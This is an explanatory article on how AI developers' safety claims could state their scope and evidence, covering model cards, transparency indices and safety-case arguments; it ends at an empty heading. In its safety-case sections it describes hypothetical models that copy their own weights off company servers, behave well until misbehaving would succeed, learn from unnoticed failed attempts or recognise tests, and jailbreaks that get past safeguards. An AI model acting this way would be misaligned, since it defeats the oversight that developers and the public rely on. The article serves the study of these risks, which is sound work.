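# Proposals to make AI safety claims state their scope and evidence

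## What a safety claim says and what it leaves out

Companies that build large AI models regularly publish statements about how dangerous those models are. A company may call a new model safe in a launch announcement. In a longer technical document, it may rate the model's risk of helping someone build a biological weapon as "low", or place the model below a danger threshold it set in advance. Each of these is a safety claim, meaning a statement that asserts or implies that the risk from a model, a deployment or a process is acceptable. Governments, customers and journalists act on such statements, and since 2019 researchers, standards writers and legislators have proposed ways to make them more exact. Broadly, they want developers to make scoped claims, which also name the system, the harm, the attacker, the deployment and the conditions.

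Most safety claims about new models rely on two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example by setting it questions about virology or a staged hacking exercise, and usually produces a score. In a red-team test, people act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave or give dangerous help. The result is a list of failures, and a short list may mean that the system is robust or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Developers report both kinds of test in a system card, sometimes called a model card, which describes a model's uses, tests, limits and safeguards and usually comes out with the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these cards as the main way developers disclose such information.

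### From a test score to a verdict

Suppose a model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public set of test prompts. That result is descriptive, and anyone with the prompts, the model and the scoring rules could check it. "The model is safe enough to release" is a normative conclusion. To draw it from the score, someone has to judge that the prompts resemble what attackers would send, that the remaining 6% is tolerable, and that attackers will not keep trying. The last assumption is weak. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

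In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for identifying normative safety claims. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to hold papers about the most capable models to a stricter standard of evidence. Under their rule, a paper makes a normative claim if its abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues for a deployment decision, for a model's position above or below a threshold, or for the adequacy of a safeguard. A score of 94% in a results table falls outside the rule unless the paper also uses it for one of these purposes. Whether a statement counts as normative depends on how governments or buyers are likely to use it, not on what its authors intended.

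The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

### Whether a model by itself can be safe

Part of what a safety claim leaves out is context. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model on its own. They are mainly concerned with misuse.

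Their clearest case is phishing. A fraudulent email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment can have the same text as an ordinary email. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer who wanted the model to refuse every phishing request would have to make it refuse to write emails. They make the same argument about biology, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about biology in general, and about disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading stories did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy, so a propagandist could use a model that never writes a falsehood.

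A refusal rule inside the model therefore blocks the marketing department and lets the fraudster through. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They also think red-teamers should stop asking whether a model can be misused, because every model can be, and that release decisions should depend on marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

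They do allow exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model needs no context to refuse it, and they put reciting memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as well, but withdrew the example in a footnote after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented. They now say a developer can still block all nude images because that trade-off is worth making, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify. This correction is important because it shifts attention from what the model knows to the harm done by wrong refusals. They expect the argument to hold less strongly for problems other than misuse, such as accidents and biased output.

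Safety engineers held a similar view long before language models. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe what can happen when an assessment leaves out that context. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner had performed well in the KC-46, a military tanker, and that this was sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the MAX-8, and nobody explained the differences to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

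Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that aligning models is not useless, and O'Keefe addresses where to put a safeguard, not what the sentence "this model is safe" can mean.

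A model with harmful aims of its own is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. It could cause harm without a malicious user, and it could keep the same dispositions across deployments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic harm of this sort by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they place the primary defence against it outside the model too. Anyone who gives that risk more weight will also want claims about the model itself.

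One of Kapoor and Narayanan's premises is also weaker now than in 2024, when they wrote that information on making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard parts were in the laboratory. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that several developers can no longer rule out "high" biological misuse risk on their own tests. This makes their argument less reassuring but does little to weaken their point about context, because the more a model can do, the more depends on who can reach it and how. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help against cyberattacks in the short run.

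### What would count as unsafe

Calling a system "safe" can also leave out the standard it was judged against. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (Manheim, 2023) compares AI models with metal rods. An engineer rates a rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, then tests it. A rod that bends too far fails, and the same rod can pass for one use and fail for another. Manheim argued that machine learning had no equivalent. Red-teamers check for the failures they know about, but they have no agreed list of requirements and no way to specify where people must not use the model. A pass carries no information if no result would have counted as a failure. Manheim concluded that a model *is* unsafe if it is released to the public without a clear statement of its safe uses, a relevant standard that it has passed and an instruction not to use it elsewhere.

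Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to that last step. One pointed out that a rod in a car is equally safe whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Another observed that grizzly bears come with no standard, yet people can talk sensibly about the situations in which a bear is safe. Manheim accepted the distinction between the facts and what anyone knows about them, and suggested a clumsier title, which said roughly that a person who cannot say what would make a system unsafe in a specific way cannot claim that it is safe in that way. Neither objection refutes this version, because it is about what people can claim.

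Manheim had also called safety testing without a standard "meaningless". A commenter thought this went too far, because the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tried and failed to get OpenAI's GPT-4 to do dangerous things, which was surely some evidence. It is some evidence, but its strength depends on how often the testers would miss a dangerous model. If they never raise a false alarm and would miss a dangerous model half of the time, a clean result halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If they would miss it nine times in ten, the odds fall by only a tenth. The miss rate depends on how good the testers were and how hard they tried, which a reader cannot learn from the word "safe". Manheim replied that people who can recognise some kinds of danger already have a rough idea of what unsafe means, and that even a vague idea would be better than current practice.

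Another objection was that standards do not stop organisations from drifting into failure, and that no company should get to say "our system is safe because it complies". Manheim replied that this makes standards insufficient, not unnecessary. He worried about how low the existing bar was. He wrote that people outside the safety field often seem to mean by "safe" only that "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone".

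### Eight parts of a scoped claim

A developer who wants to answer both complaints has eight things to state.

1. The system and its version. A model is a trained program; a system adds interfaces, filters and other components. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how easily the two blur. Google DeepMind had written a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails.
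2. The risk: which harm, and on what scale.
3. The threat actor, that is, the person or group who would misuse the model. A novice, a criminal gang and a state need different kinds of help. Some risks, such as accidents, involve no attacker, and then the developer should say so.
4. The access and deployment surface. People may reach a model through a chat app, a programming interface or a company's internal tools, or they may download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are public, others can remove the safeguards fairly easily.
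5. The kind of argument: that the model cannot cause the harm, that it would not, or that safeguards prevent it.
6. The evidence and test conditions, including who ran the tests, in what setting, and with how much elicitation (effort to draw out the most the model can do). Some proposals add a grade for the strength of the evidence.
7. The residual risk, meaning what remains after the safeguards, and the uncertainty about it.
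8. The conditions under which the claim would stop holding, such as a new version or a new tool.

Researchers have worked out parts of this list separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require a scope statement covering the system, the test environment, the components present and the uncertainty. In their hypothetical example, testers assess a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They use a launch candidate with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards off, give it no software for acting in several steps, and do not estimate the error rate of the AI judge that scores the answers. A reader can infer from these details that the result does not cover an attacker who builds an agent around the model.

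The later parts of the list are where existing work is thinnest. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found plenty of conditional claims. But many studies compared a system with a baseline without saying how much worse would be too much, and at most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after release. Even their own sample claims leave gaps. One holds that a system is safe with text-only inputs from internal sources and authorised employees as users, which settles the users and the setting and never names a harm. (In a full safety case, sub-claims would have to supply it.)

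A safety claim can state its scope in a few words. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, describes each study with a short template that has fields for the operating assumptions, the version, what is being protected and the measurement.

### An invented example

The company, model and test in this example are invented. The company's initial claim is "Model X is safe to release". The middle column of the table replaces that sentence piece by piece, and its cells form a single statement when read from top to bottom.

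| Part | The company's new wording | What it rules out, and the false inference it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.1 of Model X, running behind our filters, | Leaves out the bare model and all later versions. Nobody can assume that next month's update inherits the result. |
| Risk | poses an acceptable risk of contributing to a mass-casualty attack with a known biological agent | Leaves out hacking, fraud and harm to vulnerable users. A parent cannot read it as "safe for children". |
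| Threat actor | by people without training in biology | Leaves out experts and states. A model that cannot rescue a novice in the laboratory might still save an expert months. |
| Access and deployment surface | who reach the model through our app or paid programming interface. | Leaves out downloadable weights and unfiltered use by staff. "Safe to offer as a service" does not become "safe to give away". |
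| Kind of argument | Our filters and account monitoring prevent the harm; without them the model could give real help. | Leaves out any claim that the model lacks the knowledge. A thief who copied the weights would have all of it. |
| Evidence and test conditions | In June, twelve testers whom we hired each spent 40 hours attacking an offline copy, and none got usable answers to all 20 test questions. | Leaves out live use and longer attacks. The result does not mean that nobody can get past the filters. |
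| Residual risk and uncertainty | With so few testers, we cannot exclude that about one in five similar attackers would succeed. We did not test people who combine Model X with other models. | Stops a reader from taking "acceptable" to mean "zero". |
| Conditions for lapsing | This statement lapses if we change the model or the filters, add tools, publish the weights or learn of a repeatable way past the filters, and in any case after six months. | Stops anyone from quoting it two years later as if it were current. |

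The one-in-five figure comes from a standard calculation. If a share *p* of similar attackers could succeed in 40 hours, the chance that all twelve testers fail is (1 − *p*)¹². That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 22%, so twelve failures cannot exclude a success rate of one in five at 95% confidence. Excluding success rates above 1% would take about 300 testers, all of whom fail. Both calculations assume that the hired testers are as capable and motivated as real attackers.

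Rewriting the claim does not make Model X any safer, but it gives critics specific details to dispute. One in five may be far too high when the harm is a mass-casualty attack, and testers paid by the company may have been too lenient. The second row still includes the word "acceptable", which is a judgement the company could get wrong even if it filled in the other parts truthfully.

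## Model cards and their sections on intended use and limits

Developers have had a standard form for part of such a statement since before chatbots were common. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented in January 2019, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page "model card" with it. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google.

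Mitchell and colleagues complained that someone who wanted to use a face detector or a comment filter had no way to find out beforehand where it failed. The people it failed were often the first to find out. Joy Buolamwini, for example, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face. Makers of electronic components already published datasheets on how each part performed under different test conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted something similar for models.

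### What goes on a card

Five of the format's nine sections hold mostly descriptive facts: who made the model and which version it is, how the makers measured performance, the training data, the test data and the results. Most of the information about scope is in the other four.

Under *intended use*, the developer lists the model's main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope entries cover uses people might plausibly try and other technology they might confuse the model with. One of the paper's examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are words or pieces of words).

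Under *factors*, the developer lists conditions that could change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting. The developer makes one list of the factors that probably matter and another of those it tested, and explains any differences. Readers can compare the lists to see which factors the developer didn't test.

In the *ethical considerations* section, developers try to identify who could be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Developers who can't determine this should record that they considered the question and didn't resolve it. The *caveats and recommendations* section is for concerns not covered elsewhere, such as groups missing from the test data.

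One of the paper's two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. The intended uses are adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photos to blind people, and finding photos of smiling people in a collection. The card rules out emotion detection, explaining that the people who labelled the pictures judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. An employer hoping to measure staff morale with the program could learn from this that the evidence does not support that use.

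The list of factors that probably matter includes gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. Mitchell and colleagues tested only gender and age, because their public dataset of celebrity photographs had no labels for the rest. The program's reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men in general. They concluded that it might not suit a varied audience. A reader can tell from these results that the program is fine for sorting party photographs but unreliable on older men, and that its performance in bad light or on different skin types is unknown.

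The other sample card compares two versions of a program that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. For this reason, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for a new card with every release.

Model cards cover three of the eight parts of a scoped claim well, namely the version, the test conditions and the uncertainty. They have no place for a threat actor, because their designers were thinking about honest users and unequal error rates across groups. Developers also don't use them to argue that release is acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues expected a card to accompany a model after a review had already found that the benefits outweighed the risks. They acknowledged that the main weakness of a card is that its accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They doubted that cards could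 soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they wanted outside audits as well.

### How often developers fill the sections in

Google released a toolkit with a standard template for model cards in 2020, and Google Research described it in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*. Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, published its own guidelines for cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 model repositories on the site, or 43%, had a card as of 1 October 2022. Those models accounted for about 90% of all downloads.

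The researchers identified each card's sections with an automated keyword search, so they may have missed some with unusual wording. A section on training appeared in 74% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Only about 7% of all models, including those without a card, had a limitations section. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Of the sections on uses, 58% described what the model was for and only 8% described misapplications. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

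These figures are now out of date, and newer ones are hard to compare with them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 models on the site with a tool that extracts documentation into a machine-readable inventory. It found documented technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%.

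The 16.7% can't be compared directly with the 17.4% from four years earlier to measure improvement, because the earlier figure is a share of cards, the later one is a share of models, and the two teams detected the sections differently. The tool also found an intended use for exactly 0% of models, which can't be right. It returned the same zero for ethical considerations and for metrics, so it probably does not detect any of these fields. The sections are fairly common among popular models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards explicitly addressed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

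Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding detailed model cards affects downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models they had left alone. In the second batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%). The first batch of 26 showed no clear effect, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. This is weak evidence that cards attract users. Downloads don't show whether users respect the stated limits, and a good limitations section should lead some users to choose a different model.

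### From intended use to usage policy

The makers of a smile detector can list the jobs it was not built for, but this is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who is selling it for nearly everything. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) excludes very little in its intended-use section, which presents the model as well suited to applications that need agentic performance (carrying out tasks in several steps), advanced coding, long or mixed-media inputs, or algorithm development.

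For known limitations and acceptable usage, the card only links to the card for the previous model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). That card describes the limitations in three sentences. The model may have flaws common to its kind, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), it may sometimes be slow or time out, and its knowledge stops at January 2025. A later passage adds two main risks: users can still talk the model out of its safety rules, and its answers may get worse over a long conversation. For acceptable usage, the company refers readers to Google's Prohibited Use Policy, which applies to its generative AI products in general. It also tells developers not to build the model into systems that engage in illegal activity, compromise security, produce sexually explicit, violent or hateful material, or spread misinformation. Google Cloud's *Responsible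 AI*, a guidance page, makes customers responsible for following the policy.

A usage policy is a different sort of statement from an intended use. When Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the smile detector was not suitable for detecting emotions, they were reporting the limits of their evidence. A ban on misinformation is a condition of service. From it, customers learn what Google forbids, but not which of the permitted uses Google has tested or where the model does badly. A hospital could obey every line of the policy and still have no idea whether the model summarises discharge notes reliably. (California and the European Union have since made it a legal duty for some developers to state intended uses.)

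The most precisely scoped claims in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card are at the end, in the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind reports that the model can give accurate and actionable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages are not novel or complete enough to significantly help "low to medium resourced threat actors". The entry specifies that this result is for Deep Think mode, a setting for harder problems. One table cell therefore gives the mode, the harm, the attacker and the kind of argument, which is that the model lacks the ability. Because the cell specifies the attacker, readers can see that the claim does not cover a well-funded state.

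For cyberattacks, the model crossed Google DeepMind's "alert threshold", an early-warning line that the company sets below the level it considers critical. The company tested further and concluded that the model was still below that level. Readers who want to know how the tests worked have to follow a link to a report on the previous model. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate the reproducibility of systemic-risk conclusions in model cards as near zero because outsiders cannot trace the method. The STREAM reporting standard is an attempt to fix this for chemical and biological tests.

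Ordinary users learn less from Google DeepMind's card than from the smile detector's. For everyday harmful content, it gives only the change from the previous model, such as 0.10 percentage points for text, so readers can't work out how often the model fails. It also doesn't break down results by groups of people. Singapore has since designed an information card for chatbot users.

Anthropic's system card of June 2026 covers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. A safety claim about one configuration may therefore not hold for the other.

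In the card for the following version, Anthropic reports standard safety tests of how the model handles requests in areas that its Usage Policy covers. This partly answers the complaint about policies, because testing whether a model resists forbidden uses gives the policy some supporting evidence, though the tests add no evidence about the permitted uses.

### What the transparency index measures

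In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked at disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. Two researchers scored each item independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the result. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

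The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the drop in 2025 comes from changes in how the researchers measured. They kept only 9 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added companies they had never scored before. Only 7 companies prepared their own reports, down from 14. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

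The breakdown fits the shift from intended use to usage policy. Companies averaged 69% on their acceptable-use policies and 32% on risks, a category that now includes the limitations earlier editions scored separately. All 13 disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit, but only four published the results of pre-release risk testing at release, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also found a gap, with usage policies at 44% and risks at 24%, though it used different indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies have a motive, since capability scores help to sell a model while reporting risks could invite lawsuits.

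The index counts what companies disclose, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe or that its tests were good. Its latest edition is from 2025. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks more narrowly at how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. It describes progress as uneven and notes that companies increasingly share such information in private.

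### Whether limitation sections are boilerplate

A sceptic could object that these counts don't matter because developers fill limitations sections with stock phrases, and there is decent evidence that they do. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that developers often mentioned limitations, bias and safety evaluation but rarely described them in depth. Among the hundred most downloaded models in the study by Liang and colleagues, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, typically one such as "not intended for production". *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a language model that drafts a card section by section in the 2019 format, so a section's presence no longer proves that a person thought about it.

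Automatic text can still be informative. Liang and colleagues found that 85% of the environmental impact sections matched templates from two model-building tools. They welcomed this because the tools tracked carbon emissions that developers would otherwise have ignored.

A rough test for boilerplate is whether a sentence would still be true on another model's card. "May hallucinate" would be true on almost any card. Other limitations are specific enough to act on. Liang and colleagues quote a warning that a summary may omit information after the first 1,024 tokens of a text, and another that a model trained mainly on biomedical text may do worse in other fields. In the top hundred, about half of the limitations sections discussed weaknesses of the model and about half discussed weaknesses of the data, often alongside the disclaimers. So the objection is right about many cards, including the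 three sentences for Gemini 3 Pro, but not about the format itself.

An amendment to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) falls somewhere in between. OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". That sentence alone would fit any model, but OpenAI also told readers to weigh it together with the failures that remained, the signs that the model could recognise tests, and the gaps in its monitoring, and it clarified which tests it had built after training. These details could help someone decide how far to trust the results. OpenAI added the passage on 9 September, six days after it published the card, so anyone who read only the original version missed it.

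## Claims that a model cannot, will not or is prevented from causing harm

Google DeepMind argues in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model cannot give certain attackers much help. Anthropic's argument for Claude Fable 5 relies on safeguards that block high-risk work. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, would weaken Anthropic's argument but not Google DeepMind's. Anyone checking a safety claim therefore needs to know what kind of argument supports it.

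*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts these arguments into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. The paper is about catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but the distinctions apply to smaller harms too. In its example, a diamond is secure from a robber if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

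### Four kinds of argument

An inability claim asserts that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction. To support it, a red team lists the ways in which a user or the model itself might cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that any model capable of causing the harm should be able to do. If the harm involves a model supporting itself on the internet by earning money, one suggested proxy is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The developer trains the model on worked examples of these tasks and shows that it still fails them. If the model later passes, it may still be harmless, but the developer can no longer use this argument. The argument also fails if someone finds a way to cause the harm that needs none of the tested skills.

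A control argument claims that safeguards prevent a model from causing harm that it might cause without them. Testers assume that some users, or some copies of the model, are trying as hard as they can to get past the safeguards, and then try to do so themselves. Failed attempts support the claim if the testers are at least as good as the real adversary. A repeatable way past the safeguards refutes the claim, as does theft of the model's weights.

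Trustworthiness arguments support a propensity claim, that the model could cause the harm but is not disposed to. The evidence is good behaviour across many varied tests, plus a reason to expect the same behaviour in use. That reason is hard to provide because tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model goes badly wrong on one input in ten million. A million test prompts would miss the fault about 90% of the time, while a service handling 100 million prompts a day would trigger it about ten times daily. Clymer and colleagues accept that developers can't rule out such rare failures. They suggest arranging systems so that if one fails, others catch it. Many copies failing together would refute the claim. Clymer and colleagues worry most about a model that behaves well only until it detects a good chance that misbehaving would succeed.

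In a deference argument, the developer cites AI advisers who judge the system to be safe. The developer must show that the advisers' judgement is at least as reliable as human decision-makers' and that they report it honestly. Evidence that the advisers make systematic errors or slant their answers would defeat the argument. Because honesty is a disposition, the argument has the same problems as propensity claims. The paper described the AI systems of early 2024 as far from good enough for this role.

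Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the four arguments roughly in this order as models improve, with the inability argument failing first. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can provide, but weak on "scalability". Even a moderate scalability rating requires an argument to work for AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Such a system could probably also support itself online, so the inability argument would no longer hold. Control arguments can hold for longer because developers can strengthen the control measures, but they also fail once a model can devise evasions that no red team would think of.

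Commercial pressure also works against inability claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that the developer is actively trying to build some of the abilities that would undermine such a claim, because they make the product more useful. Some developers can already no longer claim inability for biological misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies that could not rule out the risk released models in 2025 with extra safeguards.

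### Building a case in six steps

A real product usually needs several of these arguments, and Clymer and colleagues give six steps for combining them into a safety case.

The developer first describes the decision at issue, such as letting 1,000 beta testers use a chat console, and everything it wants to deploy, including other software and the people who review flagged outputs. It then replaces "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model copying its own weights off the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting. If the case assumes that outsiders can't steal the weights, independent auditors might test this by attacking the company's security. The developer then divides the deployment into small units, such as one copy of the model and the programs that watch its output. Finally, it estimates the risk that a unit causes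 an unacceptable outcome alone, and then the risk that several units do so together.

For units acting alone, the chance of the outcome depends on how the developer reacts to catching an attempt. If a company shuts everything down the first time it catches a model trying, the outcome occurs only if some attempt succeeds first. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the company catches it with probability *c*, that chance is *s* / (*s* + *c*), given that attempts happen at all. With *s* at 1% and *c* at 50%, it is about 2%. The paper rejects the naive estimate 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of units and *p* is each one's independent chance of causing the outcome, because it ignores the developer's reaction. The estimate *s* / (*s* + *c*) is too optimistic if the model learns from attempts that failed unnoticed, so the paper suggests giving the model some practice attempts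 before measuring *s*.

Copies of a model acting together are harder to assess. If many fail at once, the company has no time to react, and testers can't easily run a trial with a thousand copies.

### One cyberattack claim from top to bottom

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a single inability argument in much more detail, using a hypothetical AI system and hypothetical test results. It was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

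The template uses claims-arguments-evidence notation, a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. A claim is a statement about the world. Evidence is a result or document that supports a claim directly. An argument is the rule that connects a claim to the smaller claims or evidence below it. The template mostly uses two such rules. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, and works only if the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. For example, it might replace "the system is bad at finding security flaws" with "the system failed this test of finding security flaws", which works only if the test is representative. The diagram shows each condition as a "side-claim", so a critic can see where to object. It also marks "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

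The table follows one branch of the template. A risk model here is a combination of a threat actor, a method and a target.

| Step | Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. | Someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the benefits into account. |
| Type of attack | It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks, meaning techniques already in use. | Monitoring will deal with new types of attack in time. |
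| Risk model and threat actor | It cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. | This is one of the easiest routes to serious harm, so a system that can't help here is unlikely to help with harder ones. |
| Proxy task | It falls short of the danger level on two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. | The exercises resemble real attacks, and the scores correspond to the skills of real people. |
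| Test setting | It falls short in automated tests with a person on hand to give hints. | This setting, along with others tested separately, covers the ways an attacker would use the system. |
| Result | It did not score above the apprentice baseline on the flaw-finding exercises. | The testers drew out as much ability as the attacker could, and the system was not holding back. |

The definitions of the actors are unusually precise. A technical non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The highest of the seven levels is a state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion over several years on one operation.

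Goemans and colleagues count something as "uplift" only if it raises an attacker to a higher skill level, so a model that let the data analyst launch a hundred times as many attacks at the same skill level would not count as providing uplift. They acknowledge this gap and ask for a framework that also covers the volume of attacks. The sample result has a smaller flaw. A system that exactly matched the apprentice baseline would not have scored above it, yet it would have reached the level that the claim about the data analyst rules out.

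The assumption about the easiest route is the weakest in the branch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model could therefore fail the easy exercises and still help with a harder attack. The assumption would be reasonable for human attackers, who usually learn simple things first.

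To set baselines for the proxy tasks, testers need to know how analysts and apprentices perform with only an internet search, but volunteers in an experiment may try less hard than criminals. The template also lists as a defeater the possibility that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks on which the system does badly.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work should attach probabilities. This could make a large difference, because a developer could be fairly confident of every step and still have a weak case. If each of the six assumptions in the table were 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

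### What the wording of a claim can hide

Lee and colleagues classify claims by their form. An absolute claim asserts outright that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, such as summarising documents in approved company settings. They treat such a claim as a placeholder. Their example names a use and a setting, but no particular result would count against it until someone adds more specific claims underneath it.

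A marginal claim is a comparison, for example that a new system is at least as safe as the previous version on benchmarks for misuse and consistency. Such a claim doesn't show that the new system is safe if the previous version was unsafe. Safety can also decline gradually over several updates, because tests can't detect very small differences. If each version's failure rate could be 5% higher than the last and still count as "no worse", ten updates could raise the failure rate by 63%.

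Capability-limited claims rest on something the system cannot do. Some depend on how people have set the system up, such as a claim that it cannot connect to the internet or outside databases, and these become false when somebody connects it. Others depend on the model itself, such as a claim that it cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside its approved knowledge base. Lee and colleagues also put trained refusals in this group, which is confusing because a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, a refusal therefore supports a trustworthiness argument. When a company writes that its model "cannot" help with an attack, readers should find out whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it, because a jailbreak makes the claim false only in the second case.

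The fourth form is the threshold-based claim. Lee and colleagues list it among their claim types but give the example under types of argument: a risk assessment shows that the system's risk is within tolerable bounds. The claim fails if the estimate is wrong or the bound is too generous. Researchers disagree about whether to use numbers here. Clymer and colleagues offer a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as a possible limit, whereas Goemans and colleagues prefer a limit in words, because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than exists. That seems right for now, though a limit in words lets a developer decide after the test what counts as unacceptable. (They concede that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.)

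### Weak elicitation

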